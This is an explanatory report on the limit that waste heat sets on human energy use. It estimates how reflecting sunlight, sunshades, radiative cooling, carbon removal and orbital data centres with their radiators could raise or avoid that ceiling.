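People would also get little warning from rising temperatures. If energy use doubled every year, about half of all the heat people had ever released would come from the latest year. By the time energy use reached 4,000 TW, the total heat released would be enough to warm the top 100 m of the oceans by only about 1.2 °C. If people then kept energy use at that level, most of the 6 °C of warming would still be to come.

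## Ways to raise the ceiling or avoid it

If the Earth reflected an extra 1% of incoming sunlight, people could release about 1,700 TW more heat without further warming. Lower greenhouse gas concentrations could allow roughly another 2,000 TW. Energy used far out in space would not count towards the ceiling, but satellites in low orbit would still send some of their heat to the Earth. If people blocked all sunlight, they could release 122,000 TW before the Earth received more heat than it does today.

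### Reflecting more sunlight

Sunlight averages 340 W/m² over the globe, so raising the albedo by ΔA reduces the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by:

ΔF = 340 × ΔA

Increasing the Earth's albedo (the fraction of sunlight it reflects) by 0.01, from 0.293 to 0.303, would reflect another 3.4 W/m², or 1,700 TW in total. If warming is limited to 6 °C, this raises the ceiling on energy use from 4,000 to 5,700 TW. Energy use growing by 2% a year would rise from the old ceiling to the new one in 18 years. Preventing any average warming from 4,000 TW of waste heat would require an albedo increase of 0.023.

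The offset can cancel the warming only on a global average. Sunlight is strongest in the tropics and stops at night, while people release most of their heat on northern land, day and night. Even a perfect offset would therefore leave some regions warmer and others cooler, and would probably shift winds and rainfall.

Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles, sunshades and a wider orbit for the Earth as ways to offset waste heat, but do not estimate how much each could offset. The estimates below use round figures.

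Reflective particles, or aerosols, are the cheapest option. Sulphur dioxide released about 20 km up turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo put at least 15 million tonnes of it there and cooled the Earth by about 0.5 °C the following year. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so people would have to keep replacing them. Offsetting 1,700 TW would probably take 20 to 50 million tonnes a year, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Each further tonne would have less effect, because crowded droplets merge into larger ones that reflect less light and fall sooner. The droplets also damage the ozone layer. Nearly all the evidence comes from volcanoes and simulations, since nobody has tried this on a scale that could measurably cool the planet.

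Bright surfaces are simple and safe but can't offset much heat. If white paint raises a roof's albedo from 0.2 to 0.6 under 200 W/m² of sunlight, and three-quarters of the extra reflected light reaches space, it offsets 60 W/m² of waste heat. The world has perhaps 200,000 square kilometres of roofs, so painting all of them would offset about 12 TW, less than the power people use now. Offsetting 1,700 TW would take 28 million square kilometres, or a fifth of all land. White sheeting over the entire Sahara might offset 800 TW, but it would get dusty, occupy the best land for solar farms and could weaken the African rains.

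A sunshade could sit between the Earth and the Sun, 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where it could keep pace with the Earth's orbit. To offset 1,700 TW, it would have to block 1.4% of the sunlight. A disc that just covered the Sun as seen from the Earth would have an area of 153 million square kilometres at that distance, so the shade would need 1.4% of that, or 2.2 million square kilometres. Nobody has built anything close to this size in space. At 10 grams per square metre, the shade would weigh 22 million tonnes. Launching it would cost about $75 trillion at $3,400 per kilogram, the approximate price of a Falcon 9 launch to low orbit that *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) uses as a benchmark. That excludes the cost of building the shade and moving it from low orbit to its final position.

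Moving the Earth is far harder. Reducing sunlight by 1.4% would mean moving the planet 0.7% farther from the Sun, or about a million kilometres. This would take as much energy as a civilisation running at 4,000 TW uses in 150 million years.

### Less light and sudden changes

Balbi and Lingam point out that dimming sunlight would leave less energy for solar panels, which could slow growth. The loss is small at first. If solar farms supplied 114 TW, dimming sunlight by 1.4% would reduce their output by 1.6 TW and offset 1,700 TW of heat from other sources. Plants would lose a similar share of their light. Offsetting 24,000 TW, however, would require blocking a fifth of all sunlight.

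A shade that blocked only infrared could avoid much of this loss. Infrared makes up about half of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 60,000 TW, and plants hardly use it for growth. Silicon panels use some of it, so they would lose part of their output.

A bigger danger is that the cooling could suddenly stop. If 3.4 W/m² of sunlight returned, the extra energy in the first year could warm the top 100 m of the oceans by about 0.4 °C, and the Earth would eventually warm by 2.6 °C. If the cooling had been offsetting greenhouse gases, people could do little to prevent this jump, because the gases stay in the air. But waste heat stops as soon as people stop using energy, and a disaster that grounded the aerosol aircraft would probably cut energy use too.

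A sunshade carries the opposite risk, because it would keep cooling the Earth if energy use collapsed. If the shade had been offsetting 4,000 TW of heat and nobody could turn it aside, the Earth would eventually cool by about 6 °C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. Aerosols are safer in this respect because they fall out of the atmosphere by themselves.

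### Letting more heat out

When the sky is clear, air absorbs little infrared at wavelengths between about 8 and 13 thousandths of a millimetre. A surface at 27 °C emits about 150 W/m² in this band, and much of it goes straight to space. Engineers have developed materials that emit strongly in this band and reflect nearly all sunlight, so they can stay cooler than the air even at noon. Their measured cooling power outdoors ranges from about 40 to 110 W/m², and companies already sell them for buildings.

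This cooling power measures the heat that the material removes from a building, so multiplying it by an area doesn't give the extra heat that the Earth loses. Soil, plants and most roofs already emit about 95% as much infrared as a perfect emitter at the same temperature, so the new material can add only about 5% of 150 W/m², or 7 W/m². Most of the benefit to the planet comes from the sunlight the material reflects, as with white paint.

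Hotter surfaces could send more heat to space. A white plate at 77 °C that emitted only in this band would send up about 290 W/m². If 70% of that reached space, disposing of 4,000 TW would take 20 million square kilometres of plates, more than twice the area of the Sahara. This estimate is optimistic, because clouds block the infrared and wind carries heat from the plates into the air. The method would also suit only concentrated sources such as power stations and data centres, since nobody could collect the heat from every car and kettle.

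Removing greenhouse gases would let more heat escape to space from the whole planet. Returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million would remove 2.37 W/m² of forcing, enough to offset 1,200 TW of waste heat. Lowering it further to the ice-age level of about 190 parts per million would offset another 1,100 TW, but plants would grow more slowly.

Hein and Rudelle treat greenhouse warming as fixed. They cite estimates that cooling the Earth by a fraction of a degree would take at least a century of massive carbon dioxide removal, and newer models in which even that has little effect. Their assumption is reasonable for the present economy but too pessimistic for a civilisation near the ceiling. If capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air takes 7 GJ, removing the 1,150 billion tonnes that people have added would take 8,000 EJ. That is 13 years of present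 energy use, but only 23 days at 4,000 TW. The oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell, which might double the amount to remove. Storing all the carbon dioxide would probably be harder than finding the energy to capture it.

### Why a refrigerator cannot cool the planet

A machine that cooled a whole country would have to put the heat somewhere, as a freezer releases its heat into the kitchen. Pumping the heat into the deep sea would only delay the problem, since 4,000 TW of heat would warm the whole ocean by 1 °C in about 44 years.

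A refrigerator can remove heat from the planet only if its radiator faces space. A perfect heat pump that takes 1,000 W from air at 15 °C and delivers it to a radiator at 77 °C needs 1,000 × (350 − 288)/288 = 215 W of work, so the radiator has to emit 1,215 W. Above the atmosphere, a square metre of radiator could shed about 500 W, so the pump would need 2.4 square metres. Removing 4,000 TW this way would take nearly 10 million square kilometres of radiator, and there is no known way to move that much heat above the atmosphere.

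Throwing hot material into space would make matters worse. A kilogram of boiling water gives up 0.36 MJ as it cools to 15 °C, but needs at least 63 MJ to escape the Earth's gravity.

### Moving energy use into space

Abbot and Malani suggest that a civilisation might avoid the heat problem by moving power generation or industry into space while people stayed on Earth. Heat from industry in space need not reach the Earth. But if only generation moves, the power beamed down still becomes added heat. Replacing nuclear power with solar power satellites would cut the heat from 3 W to 1.25 W per watt of electricity, which would delay reaching a given heat limit by 44 years if energy use grew by 2% a year.

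Kümmel also looks to space for a way past the "heat barrier", which he puts at about 300 TW, or roughly 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He expects heat on that scale to change the climate. With feedbacks included, it would warm the Earth by about 0.45 °C, so the limit is cautious. He points to the physicist Gerard O'Neill's 1970s plans for factories, colonies and solar power satellites in space. Moving factories there would reduce the heat released on Earth, but satellites that supplied the Earth with power would add to it.

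Computing is easier to move off Earth than most industries because its product is information. In November 2026 the United States authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* that SpaceX must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040. Notebookcheck expects the first prototypes of the satellite, AI1, to fly in early 2027.

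### Radiators for orbital data centres

SpaceX advertises that its satellites avoid the Earth's cooling constraints. They do avoid the need for cooling water, but a satellite has no air or water around it and can lose heat only by radiation. Turyshev calculates the heat that a square metre of radiator can shed as:

net heat flux = ε × η × σT⁴ − q

Here ε, the share of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits, is 0.90. η is 0.85, which allows for the spacecraft blocking part of the radiator's view. At a temperature T of 350 kelvin (77 °C), the radiator emits 651 W/m². It also absorbs heat q from the Sun, the Earth and the spacecraft. If q is 150 W/m², the radiator loses about 500 W/m² net. A megawatt of computing produces 1.25 MW of heat once pumps and other equipment are included, so it needs 2,500 square metres of radiator. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of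 MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same values and puts the radiator's mass at 12.5 tonnes.

Raising the radiator's temperature to 400 kelvin would almost halve its area, to 1,300 square metres. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and a radiator at 77 °C already leaves little margin. Dust and debris also puncture large radiators more often, so Turyshev recommends dividing them into sections that can fail separately. If the cooling fails, there is little time to react. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the example of a 25 kg computing unit that produces 5 kW of heat. Without cooling, it warms by 0.4 °C a second and uses up a 25 °C margin in about a minute.

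Other designs use cooler or smaller radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) combines solar cells, chips and radiators in the same panels, which run at 20 to 30 °C and are cooled without moving parts. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) gives each small computing node its own 2 kW radiator. AI1's computers use 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak, according to Quartz (2026), and its radiator has an area of up to 110 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware.

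| Design | Basis | Radiator area per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal case (Turyshev) | 651 W/m², no absorbed heat | 1,500 m² |
| Base case (Turyshev) | 1.25 MW of heat at 500 W/m² | 2,500 m² |
| Combined panels | 370 W/m² from one side | 2,700 m² |
| Tethered nodes | 2 kW from a panel of 2 m × 3 m | 3,000 m² |
| SpaceX AI1 | 120 kW from 110 m² | 920 m² |
| International Space Station | 70 kW from 422 m² | 6,000 m² |

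AI1's figure looks too good if only one side of its radiator emits heat. By Turyshev's formula, the radiator would then have to run at about 138 °C, which is too hot for the chips. The 110 square metres is probably the area of the panel, with both sides radiating. At 500 W/m², the two sides' combined 220 square metres would shed 110 kW, close to the average load.

### How much of the heat comes back

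A satellite in low orbit does not send all its heat into deep space, because the Earth fills much of its view. AI1's solar panels produce 250 W of electricity per square metre from 1,360 W of sunlight. If they absorb 90% of that sunlight, the satellite has to radiate 4.9 W for each watt of electricity. From a flat panel edge-on to the Earth at a height of 1,000 km, about 19% of the infrared strikes the planet. The added heat is therefore:

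4.9 × 0.19 = 0.9 W per watt of electricity

Nearly all the sunlight used in orbit would otherwise have missed the Earth. The air absorbs part of this infrared high up, where it warms the surface less, so 0.9 W is an upper estimate. That is less than the 3 W from nuclear power on the ground, but more than the heat from wind power or from solar panels on water. Low orbit therefore raises the ceiling for computing but doesn't remove it. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, less than 1% of the infrared reaches the Earth. Balbi and Lingam also suggest moving industry to uninhabited worlds. If it were on the Moon, well under a thousandth of its infrared would reach the Earth.

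Launches also add some heat. A large rocket might burn 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes. At 40 kg per kilowatt of computing, near the low end of Turyshev's range, the launch heat averages 0.13 W per watt of computing over a five-year life.

A million AI1 satellites would supply 0.12 TW of computing and return up to 0.11 TW of heat to the Earth. The same computing on the ground would take about 0.24 TW of primary energy, so moving it to orbit would postpone the heat ceiling by about four months if energy use grew 2% a year. Moving 4,000 TW of energy use to orbit would take 33 billion such satellites, probably built from material mined on the Moon or asteroids.

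Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Turyshev estimates that ordinary computing in orbit for users on Earth could compete only if building and launching a satellite together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Launch alone now costs more than $3,000 per kilogram. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) also reports concerns about collisions, interference with astronomy, and the effects on the atmosphere of satellites burning up.

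### How much time blocking all sunlight would gain

Abbot and Malani dismiss reflecting sunlight as a solution because even blocking all of it would delay the limit only marginally. This is correct for their limit, the boiling point of water. By the formula they take from Murphy, the Earth reaches 100 °C when people release 264,000 TW of heat. Without sunlight, the figure rises to 386,000 TW, which energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach only ln(386/264)/0.023 = 17 years later.

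The claim holds at the boiling point, where waste heat is already more than twice the absorbed sunlight and removing the sunlight makes little difference, but it fails for lower temperature limits. At 1 °C of warming, sunlight supplies about 180 times as much heat as people do. Removing it would allow energy use to grow about 180-fold before reaching the same limit, which would take more than two centuries.

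The table compares the two cases at 2.3% growth. The first three rows include climate feedbacks.

| Limit | Ceiling with normal sunlight | Ceiling with no sunlight | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 670 TW | 122,700 TW | 227 years |
| 6 °C | 4,000 TW | 126,000 TW | 150 years |
| 12 °C | 8,000 TW | 130,000 TW | 121 years |
| Water boils (Murphy's formula) | 264,000 TW | 386,000 TW | 17 years |

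Leaving out feedbacks would reduce the gain for 1 °C to 186 years. The claim also fails for Abbot and Malani's other limit, a runaway greenhouse, which they expect after about 300 years. If the runaway starts when the Earth absorbs 10% to 21% more heat than now, blocking all sunlight would delay it by 76 to 104 years.

A small offset also gains more time under a stricter limit. Raising the albedo by 0.01 gains 56 years if the limit is 1 °C of warming, 16 years if it is 6 °C, and about three months if it is the boiling point.

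People would have to dim the sunlight gradually, as their own heat replaced it, or the Earth would freeze. They would also need lamps for any plants they wanted to keep. Matching the visible sunlight that now reaches land and sea would take about 60,000 TW, all of which would become waste heat.

If all sunlight were blocked and the atmosphere stayed as it is today, people could use about 122,000 TW without making the Earth warmer than it is now. That is 6,100 times what they use today, and growth of 2.3% a year would reach it in about 380 years. Using more than that on the ground would raise the temperature above today's unless people also weakened the greenhouse effect. Even with no greenhouse effect, a surface at today's average temperature could radiate only 199,000 TW, which energy use would reach 21 years later at the same growth rate.
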